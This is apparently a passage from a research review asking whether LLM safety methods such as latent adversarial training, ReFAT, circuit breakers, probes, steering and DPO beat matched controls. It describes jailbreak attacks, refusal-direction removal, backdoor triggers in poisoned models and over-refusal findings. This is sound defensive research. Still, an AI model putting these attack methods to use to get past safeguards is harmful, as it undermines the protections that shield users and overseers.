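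### Where the harmful prompt is unknown

The wrapper argument for changing the objective concerned behaviours that developers can't trigger. LAT tests this directly on five models in which others had planted a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches the model to harmful answers. The team tried to remove each backdoor without knowing the phrase. The control was DPO on the same preference data for the same number of steps.

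They also ran both methods on prompts with reconstructed triggers, which are guesses at the secret phrases from an earlier competition. This gives a two-by-two design that tests better data and a new objective, separately and together. A model rated the safety of responses given with the secret phrase present, and the scores below are averages over the five backdoors. Higher is safer, and the untreated models scored −9.3.

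| Safety score with the backdoor phrase | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | −6.3 | 1.9 |
| Prompts with reconstructed triggers | −5.0 | 2.6 |

The objective is clearly a bigger factor than the prompts. Latent attacks add 8.2 points on the ordinary prompts and 7.6 on the better ones, while the better prompts add 1.3 points under DPO and 0.7 with latent attacks. The two changes hardly interact, so their order makes little difference. Both methods kept scores high when the trigger phrase was absent. Perfectly reconstructed triggers would presumably have helped DPO a lot more, but then the backdoor would no longer be hidden.

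In the team's experiments on removing hazardous knowledge, adding latent attacks helped much more on biology than on cyber-attacks. The ordinary objective was gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of hazardous texts. It cut Zephyr's score on questions about dangerous biology from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks on the same texts cut it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about cyber-attacks, gradient ascent alone cut the score from 43.2% to 30.1%, and adding latent attacks lowered it only slightly further, to 29.6%. Each method produced one model that took both tests, and the model trained with latent attacks kept more general knowledge (56.6% against 48.0% for gradient ascent alone).

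### Removing the refusal direction during training

ReFAT's control is the closest to plain SFT on refusals, and in some ways the cleanest. Both the control and the ReFAT model train on harmful requests from the circuit-breaker dataset. ReFAT needs 50% more forward passes than the control but no extra backward passes, so extra compute is unlikely to explain a large gap between the two models. ReFAT tested both models on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges.

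The table gives averages over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people.

| Average attack success rate | Starting model | Refusal training (control) | ReFAT | Data effect | Objective effect | Objective's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% | 0.0 | 8.7 | almost 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 29.3 | 23.2 | 44% |
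| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% | 8.3 | 17.3 | 68% |

I̶n̶ ̶a̶l̶l̶

 three pairs, over-refusal was about the same. On 100 borderline questions from XSTest, Llama-3 answered 96.4% after refusal training and 97.6% after ReFAT, Mistral answered 88.4% both times, and Gemma answered 88.4% and 88.7%. The paper gives no variation between seeds, but on Llama-3 the gap for PAIR alone (29.1% against 11.5%) is about six standard errors wide if we count only the luck of which requests were in the test.

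I excluded one attack from these averages, removing the refusal direction, because ReFAT trains against it. ReFAT resisted this attack much better than the control did. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 10.4% of the time against ReFAT and 50.8% against the control. Including it changes the objective's share to 97% on Llama-3, 52% on Mistral and 54% on Gemma.

How much of the safety gain comes from the data and how much from the training objective depends a lot on the type of attack. Refusal training accounted for most of the gain against fixed templates. It lowered their success rate on Mistral from 72.9% to 15.3%, and ReFAT lowered it to 6.5%. On Gemma, both methods ended at 9.9%. Refusal training helped little against GCG, which adapts to the model. GCG's success rate on Mistral fell from 63.5% to 57.5% with refusal training and to 16.6% with ReFAT. On Gemma, it fell from 61.4% to 54.7%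 and 11.6%, respectively. On these two models, the data therefore accounts for roughly 13% of the gain against GCG and at least 87% of the gain against fixed templates. A paper's results could support either the data view or the objective view, depending on which attacks it tested.

Some GCG suffixes still got past ReFAT by making the model switch to Italian or heavy slang. The team suspects this worked because they computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions.

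### Three kinds of refusal training

The LAT and ReFAT papers report different effects of refusal training on the same model under the same kind of attack. In the LAT paper, refusal training lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 19.7% to 3.9%. In the ReFAT paper, the rate rose from 27.1% to 28.3%. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from 20.8% to 12.6%.

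The most obvious difference between the controls is the away term, which trains the LAT control to avoid harmful responses, while the ReFAT control only imitates refusals. If this explains the different results, much of the apparent data effect in the LAT paper comes from an addition to the SFT loss. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-2 control also had an away term, and GCG did slightly better against it than against the starting model. The training requests, refusals and settings also differ between the papers. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this, which is to train Llama-3 on one dataset with plain SFT, with the away term, and with each of the attacks.

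None of these controls used carefully reasoned responses either, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Running CAPO without the attack

CAPO starts from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(r) - \Delta(h) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

CAPO computes the current model's probabilities in this loss under an embedding attack, but leaves the attack out of the reference model. Without the attack it is just IPO. Xhonneux and colleagues ran that version on two small models:

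| GCG success rate | Starting model | IPO (control) | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.0% | 67.5% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Each change between the starting model and the control is one request out of the 40 tested. CAPO differs from the control by 20 requests on Gemma and 11 on Phi-3, too many to attribute to luck in the choice of requests. Over-refusal can't explain the Gemma result, because the CAPO model answered all 40 harmless requests in another test. The Phi-3 CAPO model answered 90% of them, down from 97.5% for the starting model.

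Extra compute doesn't seem to explain adversarial training's advantage either. A version of CAPO that used one gradient step for the attack instead of ten lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, more than the full version did, and ReFAT takes little compute. However, LAT was never compared with a control given nine times the passes.

However, the control's dataset was probably unusually weak. Every refusal in it is the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", so a model could learn very little by imitating it. The control was also tested only against GCG, the attack against which the ReFAT controls did worst.

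The CAT paper reports no run without the attack. The original R2D2 experiments didn't isolate the attack's effect either, because they compared the trained model with Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model but didn't train on R2D2's harmful requests. The Llama-2 table above is better evidence about R2D2, since Sheshadri and colleagues describe their R2D2 run as an addition to refusal training. That run beat the control by 9.6 points on average and answered a similar share of harmless requests (93.8%, compared with 93.6% for the control).

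### How much of the gain is over-refusal?

That 93.8% may make R2D2 look better than it is. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the original R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, yet it would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. Phi-3 trained with CAT had a milder version of the problem, answering 65% of the harmless commands.

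Standard tests of usefulness can miss this completely because many leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. A model may refuse far more with the template than without it, so the safety and usefulness tests need to use the same formatting.

Yi and colleagues ran a harder test of over-refusal, using 130 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from the OR-Bench benchmark. On Llama-3-8B, LAT cut the average success rate over five attacks to 6.1%, compared with 29.3% for refusal training. But it also refused 44.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 18.6% for refusal training. LAT's lower attack success rate therefore doesn't count as a gain by the definition used here, even though LAT appeared to cause almost no over-refusal in its developers' own test.

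Their results for ReFAT are mixed:

| Attack success rate / over-refusal | Starting model | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.3% / 10.0% | 29.3% / 18.6% | 22.5% / 29.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% / 22.5% | 50.8% / 49.2% | 57.0% / 45.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 25.7% / 13.1% | 20.1% / 23.1% | 14.2% / 23.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 55.6% / 28.5% | 49.4% / 30.2% | 52.8% / 31.0% |

ReFAT clearly beats refusal training at equal over-refusal only on Gemma. On Mistral, it did 6 points worse than refusal training, although its developers found a 23-point advantage.

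I would not put too much weight on this table. Yi and colleagues don't say whether the refusal-training baseline used the same examples as ReFAT, so it may not be a matched control. They were also testing their own variant of ReFAT, which removes only the most stable parts of the refusal direction, so they had less reason to tune ReFAT well. They also report their own method's over-refusal on Llama-3 as 26.2% in one place and 36.2% in another. Still, the table suggests that the large effects of the training objective in the ReFAT paper may depend on that paper's particular settings.

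On Mistral, the adversarial training in their own method, used alone, cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 94.3% to 10.7%, but the model then refused 83.1% of harmless borderline questions. Adding a correction that shifts activations while the model is answering reduced over-refusal to 45.0% but raised the attack's success rate to 26.4%. With refusal training, the model refused 49.2% of these questions and the attack still succeeded 82.4% of the time, which suggests that over-refusal alone provides little robustness against this attack.

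### Attacks on the refusal direction itself

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusal direction without a jailbreak prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat as released, a version with further embedding-space training, and a version with further latent training.

The latent-trained model was weaker than the embedding-trained model, and slightly weaker than the released model, when the refusal direction came from its own activations. It held up better against directions computed from the released model. Latent training may concentrate refusal into fewer directions, which would make it easier to find and remove. The latent-trained model's direction was also the most effective against the other two models.

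The released and latent-trained models aren't a matched comparison, because the released model had none of the additional training. If anything, that training should have favoured the latent-trained model. Reusing an attack computed from the control could make the latent-trained model look more robust than it is, so each model needs to be tested with an attack computed from its own activations.

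## Do circuit breakers and other activation-based methods beat text-based training on the same data?

Circuit breakers, unlike latent adversarial training, apply the training loss to the activations themselves, so they are a good test of whether the objective matters. But the paper that introduced them did not train a comparison model on the same examples with an ordinary objective. Later studies came closer to that comparison, with mixed results. Circuit breakers mostly beat refusal training on ordinary chat models, though they were also trained on extra data, and they did worse than DPO on one reasoning model. Two other activation-based methods, steering and activation consistency training, stopped fewer jailbreaks than text-based training.

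### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues tested a kind of circuit breaker called representation rerouting, which needs two sets of text. For the harmful set, the team used an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers, then removed anything that closely resembled a request in HarmBench. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations, harmless questions from XSTest and, for Llama 3, refusals.

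Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small trainable additions to its weights. At each step both copies read some harmful text $x_s$ and some retain text $x_r$. Write $a_0(x)$ for the frozen copy's activations at the chosen layers (10 and 20) and $a(x)$ for the trained copy's. The loss on the harmful text is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_0(x_s)\cdot a(x_s)}{\|a_0(x_s)\|\,\|a(x_s)\|}\right)$$

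The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations. It is 1 at the beginning, when the copies are identical, and 0 when the activations are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the maximum removes any reason to turn them further than a right angle. The loss on the retain text is the distance between the two copies:

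$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|a_0(x_r) - a(x_r)\|$$

The weights on these losses change as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$ the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Training began with almost all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ended with the two losses weighted equally. The constant $\alpha$ was 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama 3. A run took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

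The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Sometimes the model refuses, and sometimes it starts to answer and then produces meaningless text. The retain set includes refusals, but the retain loss only keeps the model's activations on them from changing, whereas SFT would make those refusals more probable.

### What the headline averages compare

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers, trained by rerouting, on plain requests and nine attacks. Rerouting cut the average attack success rate across these ten tests from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, although later attacks got past circuit breakers much more often.

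The results table labels both untouched models "refusal trained", but neither had refusal training on the new examples, and the paper's appendix describes Mistral-7B as a model without refusal training. So the Mistral comparison is between a model trained with a new method on a large safety dataset and a model with very little safety training.

The only other baseline, R2D2, started from a different version of Mistral-7B and used different training data. Its average attack success rate was 31.7%, but it did better than rerouting against GCG (7.8% versus 11.2%) and translated requests (4.7% versus 7.3%). R2D2 refused 10.6% of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, while the rerouted model refused 3.4%.

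The appendix has ablations of the data and the loss, averaged over six settings:

| Variant of the method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting as published | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Without harmful texts chosen to get past refusals | 5.8% | not tested |
| Without refusals in the retain set | 0.6% | not tested |
| Pushing activations towards a new random vector at each step | 9.7% | 6.1% |
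| Pushing activations towards one fixed random vector | training failed | 2.8% |

The variant without refusals looks safest on Llama 3, but it made the model less capable. On Mistral, the fixed random vector did better against attacks than the published loss, but the model's score for ordinary conversation fell from 7.5 to 7.1 out of 10. The cosine loss seems to be a good compromise that trains reliably, though whether it is more robust than other activation losses depends on the model. Every row in the table uses an activation loss, so the table has no matched control trained on the same data with a text-based loss.

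In another experiment, the team split the harmful set into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model best resisted requests in its own category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized to the others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Rerouting needs examples of each sort of harm, though it may not need examples of each attack.

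The closest thing to the missing control is ReFAT's refusal-training baseline, which used harmful requests from the circuit-breaker dataset. On Mistral, 41.6% of attacks still succeeded against this baseline, compared with 9.8% for circuit breakers. The attacks and settings were different, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of the training objective.

### Probes trained on the same examples

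Zou and colleagues did run one comparison on the same data, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations and leave the model unchanged. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to tell the harmful set from the retain set, one token at a time. If a probe flags any token while the model is answering, the system stops and replaces the answer with a refusal. They set the thresholds so that the probes raised false alarms on WildChat about as often as the rerouted model refused.

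| Average attack success rate, five settings | Untouched model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The better probe achieved 96% of rerouting's improvement on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3. On Mistral, it did slightly better than rerouting against handwritten jailbreaks and against attacks on the input embeddings. Over-refusal rates on WildChat were nearly identical (3.6% and 3.4% on Mistral, 6.2% for both on Llama 3).

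The probes had an easier test than rerouting, though, because GCG and the embedding attack targeted only the language model and made no attempt to keep its activations looking harmless to the probe. When testing rerouting, the attacks targeted the defended model itself. An attacker who knew about the probe would probably succeed more often, so these figures may understate rerouting's advantage.

Fabien Roger, whom Zou and colleagues thank for feedback, had given a 70% chance that well-made probes would match or beat rerouting with the same data. After the team released its code and the probe results, Roger spent a day on experiments, judged the linear probes reasonable, and accepted that the prediction had failed. The probes had accidentally been trained on fewer examples than rerouting, but this made no significant difference. In a quick attempt, a classifier with trainable additions to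 the model's weights, like those in rerouting, did worse than the linear probe. This is weak evidence that rerouting's extra parameters don't fully explain its lead.

Roger thought very highly of the dataset, which was larger and better than earlier collections of harmful requests and overlapped heavily with HarmBench in the kinds of task it covered. Roger guessed that ordinary adversarial training on it would produce a much better model than the paper's baselines, but still gave an 80% chance that such a model would do worse than rerouting and a 60% chance that it would do worse than the probes. These are only forecasts, and one of Roger's had just proved wrong. Still, Roger had publicly doubted the method and was now predicting that both the data and the objective have a real effect. Like the sceptics, Roger attributed the objective's effect mainly to good settings that transfer between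 models, and expected probes to match rerouting if they received equal effort.

One of Roger's experiments also shows how much this method's measured results depend on the judge. On 50 requests, embedding attacks succeeded against the rerouted Llama model 50% to 56% of the time, while the paper reports 9.6%. Roger later attributed the difference to trusting the automatic judge, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked its verdicts by hand.

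Probes and text classifiers have had a fairer contest with each other. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four probes and one text classifier on 20,000 examples from the same source, then tested them on responses to jailbreaks. The text classifier was slightly better at judging finished responses. Given one harmful and one harmless response at random, it ranked them correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best probe. A circuit breaker has to act before the response is finished, however, and there the order reversed. One of the probes caught 91.3% of harmful responses as the model wrote them, with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. The text classifier caught 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. (A specialised text monitor trained on other data caught 94.8%, so reading text is not a hopeless approach.)

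### Rerouting and refusal training on the same requests

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, came closest to a matched-data control for rerouting. They wanted to stop attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. In one such attack, ActorAttack, the attacker approaches the harmful subject through related people and things. In RedQueen, the attacker pretends to want to prevent harm, and in Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards harmful ones.

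The team trained models on harmful conversations from one dataset using several methods. SFT trained the model to respond with refusals. DPO trained it to prefer those refusals to harmful responses that the team had added. Rerouting used the harmful responses without refusal targets. The table averages the results over the three attacks and over four tests of over-refusal.

| Attack success rate / over-refusal | Starting model | SFT on refusals | DPO | Rerouting |
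|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2% / 9.4% | 9.3% / 37.2% | 12.2% / 26.7% | 9.0% / 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% / 12.1% | 25.8% / 45.9% | 30.5% / 30.5% | 12.8% / 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% / 8.2% | 15.0% / 46.7% | 24.7% / 22.8% | 11.0% / 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0% / 4.8% | 26.0% / 47.2% | 43.8% / 7.9% | 12.0% / 47.8% |

On Mistral and the larger Qwen model, rerouting's attack success rate is 13 and 14 points lower than SFT's, with almost identical over-refusal. On the smaller Qwen model, rerouting has a lower attack success rate and also refuses fewer harmless requests. On Llama 3, the two are practically tied. Rerouting is harder to rank against DPO, which lets more attacks through but refuses far fewer harmless requests, especially on the larger Qwen model. To rank them, someone would have to retune one method until their over-refusal rates matched.

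This looks like decent evidence for the objective view, but the rerouted models also trained on the single-turn examples from the original circuit-breaker dataset, and the SFT models did not. When Lu and colleagues used rerouting on the smaller Qwen model with only the single-turn examples, the average attack success rate fell from 59.2% to 34.8%. The single-turn examples could plausibly explain a 13-point lead, even if most of their effect overlaps with that of the multi-turn examples.

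The same ablation gives a large data effect with the rerouting loss held fixed. ActorAttack succeeded 63.0% of the time after single-turn training and 15.5% after the team added the multi-turn examples. Zou and colleagues had argued that harmful states don't depend on the attack that leads to them. If that were fully true, the single-turn examples should have been enough. (Their paper does limit its claims to single-turn conversations.)

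The multi-turn examples also raised over-refusal on the OR-Bench test from 6.7% to 34.0%. Adding 500 borderline questions with helpful answers to the retain set brought it back to 6.3% without changing ActorAttack's success rate. These questions came from the same source as OR-Bench, and they helped much less on XSTest, whose questions are handwritten. The team then added a loss that pushes the model's activations on refusals away from its activations on harmless borderline answers. Average over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 11.9%, while attack success stayed about the same (12.8% and 13.7%). Because this step changed the loss on a fixed dataset, the drop in over-refusal is a reasonably clean effect of the objective.

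Rerouting did badly on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Averaged over plain requests, ActorAttack and RedQueen, attacks succeeded 65.8% of the time before either method was applied, 61.8% after rerouting and 40.3% after DPO. The model trained with DPO also refused fewer harmless requests than the rerouted one. On a reasoning model based on Qwen, the two methods were only about 3 points apart. Lu and colleagues suggest that activations may be arranged differently in reasoning models. Another possible explanation is that settings chosen for chat models don't work as well on reasoning models, which would fit Roger's explanation of why rerouting works.

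### Making harmful text less probable

A text-based method can also learn from harmful responses without being given refusals to imitate. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this by keeping only the part of DPO that lowers the probability of the rejected response, which here is the harmful one. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models in their own setup with NPO, rerouting and a new activation-based method called RepBend. RepBend moves the model's activations on harmful text away from their original values, keeps activations on safe text in place, and makes activations on different harmful requests resemble one another so that the model refuses consistently.

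In the table, the black-box attacks need no access to the model's internals, and the white-box attacks are GCG, prefilling and an attack on the input embeddings. The over-refusal rows show averages over XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| | NPO | Rerouting | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, black-box attacks | 1.2% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B, white-box attacks | 13.6% | 28.1% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 30.6% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
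| Llama-3-8B, black-box attacks | 1.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, white-box attacks | 26.5% | 18.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 41.2% | 13.2% | 13.3% |

NPO has a lower attack success rate than rerouting in three of the four comparisons, but it also leaves three to four times as many harmless prompts unanswered, so its lead doesn't hold once those are counted. RepBend is stronger evidence for activation-based methods. It is far better than NPO against white-box attacks and refuses much less, though it is about 2 points worse against black-box attacks. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute NPO's weakness to its loss, which acts on the model's outputs and not on its activations. But rerouting does act on activations, and the embedding attack still succeeded against it 41.7% of the time on Llama 3, so training on activations is evidently not enough by itself.

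NPO may also be a fragile baseline. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* because it had done well in the RepBend experiments, but they could not get it to work on their own tests, even after much tuning.

Over-refusal scores for the released circuit-breaker models can also be misleading, because their retain set included XSTest, which many later papers use to measure over-refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) avoids the problem by retraining circuit breakers without the XSTest questions. Such overlap can have a large effect. In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, the released Llama 3 circuit breaker answered 85.8% of the XSTest questions, which it had trained on, but only 52.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Their own rerouted version, whose training data apparently came partly from WildJailbreak,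 answered 84.4% of the XSTest questions and 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

### Steering against DPO

Guan and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison between a text-based method and activation-based ones. They used the same 5,406 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to one prompt, for DPO and for three kinds of steering. Steering alters the model's activations while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. Rerouting trains the weights, so a poor result for steering is not evidence that rerouting would lose to DPO.

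Two of the steering methods add a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. Contrastive steering uses the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe responses, and probe-based steering uses the direction a linear classifier finds to separate them. Flow steering trains a small separate network to move activations from the unsafe region to the safe one. The attacks were AIM, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, and refusal suppression, which forbids the usual words of refusal.

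| Average of three models | Untouched model | DPO | Contrastive | Probe-based | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, attack success rate | 41.1% | 2.7% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 30.8% |
| Refusal suppression, attack success rate | 28.8% | 1.7% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| Over-refusal | 20.5% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 28.1% |

The fixed vectors had almost no effect. Flow steering helped, but DPO was 28 points better against AIM with about the same over-refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO cut AIM's success rate from 16.6% to zero, and the trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original model.

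With little data, flow steering does better than DPO. On the smallest model (Qwen2.5-1.5B), refusal suppression succeeded 34.9% of the time before any training. Training on 200 pairs lowered this to 27.4% with flow steering and only 33.5% with DPO, a gap several times larger than the variation over three seeds. The two methods were close at 1,000 pairs. With all 5,406 pairs, flow steering was still at 25.6%, while DPO had reached 0.3%. This would be expected if steering can find a useful direction from a few examples but has too little freedom to use many more.

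These pairs were also carefully filtered. When the team trained with DPO on the full, unfiltered dataset of 63,094 pairs, refusal suppression succeeded 9.9% of the time. The filtered set, a twelfth of the size, gave a much safer model with the same loss function.

The comparison probably somewhat understated how well flow steering can work, because Guan and colleagues fixed its strength in advance. In a separate sweep on the smallest model, with less training data, roughly doubling the strength at one layer cut attack success from 38.8% to 26.2% and raised over-refusal by only 1.5 points. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap with DPO, but the gap was large. The attacks were fixed prompts that did not adapt to either defence, and many of the results come from a single seed.

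### Consistency training

Irpan and colleagues trained models to respond to a jailbreak prompt as they would to the plain request, and compared text and activations as training targets. For each model, they collected 830 to 1,330 cases in which it refused a harmful request but complied once the request was wrapped in a jailbreak.

The text-level method takes the model's own refusal of the plain request and trains the model, with ordinary SFT, to give that refusal to the wrapped one. The activation-level method ignores responses altogether. It trains the model so that its activations $h$ on the wrapped request match the original model's activations $h^0$ on the plain one:

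$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^0_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and over the token positions $t$ at the end of the prompt where the two versions are identical. This loss moves activations to a state from which the model is known to refuse, whereas rerouting moves them away from a harmful state without specifying where they should end up.

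The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table averages two jailbreak tests and two tests of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Attack success rate / over-refusal | Untouched model | Activation-level | Text-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% / 17.5% | 19.4% / 18.5% | 9.5% / 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% / 16.2% | 19.1% / 14.6% | 10.5% / 18.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 6.2% | 57.8% / 5.3% | 27.0% / 10.8% |
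| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 5.0% | 47.5% / 2.9% | 14.7% / 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 6.2% | 38.1% / 11.7% | 5.7% / 24.5% |

The text-level loss gave the better defense on all five models. On the two Gemma 2 models it led by about 9 or 10 points, and the differences in over-refusal are too small to be reliable with 191 harmless prompts. On Gemini it led by 32 points, but the model trained with it refused twice as many harmless prompts as the one trained with the activation-level loss, so some of that lead probably comes from refusing more prompts overall. The activation-level loss lowered over-refusal on three of the four Gemma models and raised it little, if at all, on the fourth. Someone who cares most about avoiding needless refusals might reasonably prefer it.

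Irpan and colleagues expected the activation-level loss either to fail completely or to be much more effective, and they write that they were wrong. Training Gemini with both losses gave about the same result as the text-level loss alone, possibly because the text-level loss's gradients dominated. In a related experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B not to agree with users' mistakes, text-level training made the model's answers to the two versions of a prompt more consistent but moved its activations on them further apart. So a model can learn to ignore a misleading prompt without returning to the internal state it would have had if the prompt were absent.

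The team also ran SFT on responses from an older model instead of the model's own. They call these responses stale and expected them to do harm. On Gemma 3 4B, the stale responses were much better at stopping one set of jailbreaks (3.9% succeeded, against 33.7% with the model's own responses) but caused more needless refusals. On Gemini, they led to more successful jailbreaks (11.2% against 2.9%) but fewer needless refusals. With the same SFT loss, changing which model wrote the responses therefore made about as much difference on those Gemma jailbreaks as the choice between text and activations made on average. A text-based baseline trained on another model's responses could thus make an activation-based method look much better or much worse than it is.

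## Do preference training and reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data?

Training responses are especially hard to hold fixed in preference training and reinforcement learning, because DPO uses rejected responses that SFT doesn't, and reinforcement learning has the model write new responses throughout training. In the best-matched safety experiment, reinforcement learning stopped many more jailbreaks than SFT on the same prompts. In another, it beat SFT by a few points on plain harmful requests. DPO's results against SFT are much less consistent.

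### What "same data" can mean

The difference between SFT and DPO is easiest to see in their gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model. Write $m = \Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$ for the margin inside the DPO loss, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

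DPO's steps get smaller as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. DPO also has a term for the rejected response, which SFT lacks. SFT on the preferred responses therefore uses the same prompts as DPO but only half of the responses, unless it adds a term that pushes the model away from the rejected ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes a response $y$ and receives a reward $R(x,y)$. The gradient of the expected reward is

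$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, each reinforcement learning update is an SFT step on the good responses the model has just written. Most algorithms add refinements to this. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the worse-than-average ones less likely. But much of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT is where the responses come from. Reinforcement learning also needs something to compute the reward, often a model trained on many human preferences, and those preferences are extra data too.

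Several SFT controls are possible, and they leave different explanations open:

| What the SFT control trains on | What could still explain a gap |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses | The rejected responses or the new loss |
| Preferred responses, plus an away term for the rejected ones | The form of the new loss |
| Another model's responses, filtered by the same reward | Training on the policy's own responses, or the new loss |
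| The trained policy's responses, filtered by the same reward | The new loss, or fresh responses at each stage of training |

Papers often train the methods they compare on the same prompts but different responses. *QA-LIGN* (2025) compares GRPO with DPO on the same harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. DPO's preferred responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its rejected ones from an uncensored version of that model, whereas the GRPO model generated its own responses. The SFT variant used a separate set of 500 prompts. *QA-LIGN* also runs DPO for eight times as many steps, which helps check whether the baseline only needed more training.

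### Reinforcement learning as a second stage

Many well-known safety methods run reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so comparing the model before and after the second stage doesn't give a matched control. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewrites with SFT. They then used reinforcement learning, with a model judging which answers better followed the principles. Crowdworkers rated the final model as less harmful than the SFT model. But the final model also had more training, more prompts and a new source of feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

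*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then trains a language model to raise the helpfulness score while limiting the harm score. Training starts from Alpaca-7B, which had already had SFT on general instructions. The resulting model beats Alpaca-7B, but this only shows improvement over the starting model. A matched control would have been Alpaca-7B with further SFT on the safer responses in the preference data.

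OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more elaborate version of the same sequence. The developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, had a reasoning model write its reasoning and answer, and filtered the results with a reward model that could read the policy. They then removed the policy from the prompt and ran SFT, so that the model learned to recall the policy by itself. The same reward model then provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Because both stages used the same reward model, a developer could build a good control fairly easily by using the second stage's computing power on more filtered SFT examples instead. The headline results compare o1, a model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models differ in nearly everything, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

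### DPO and SFT in an artificial language

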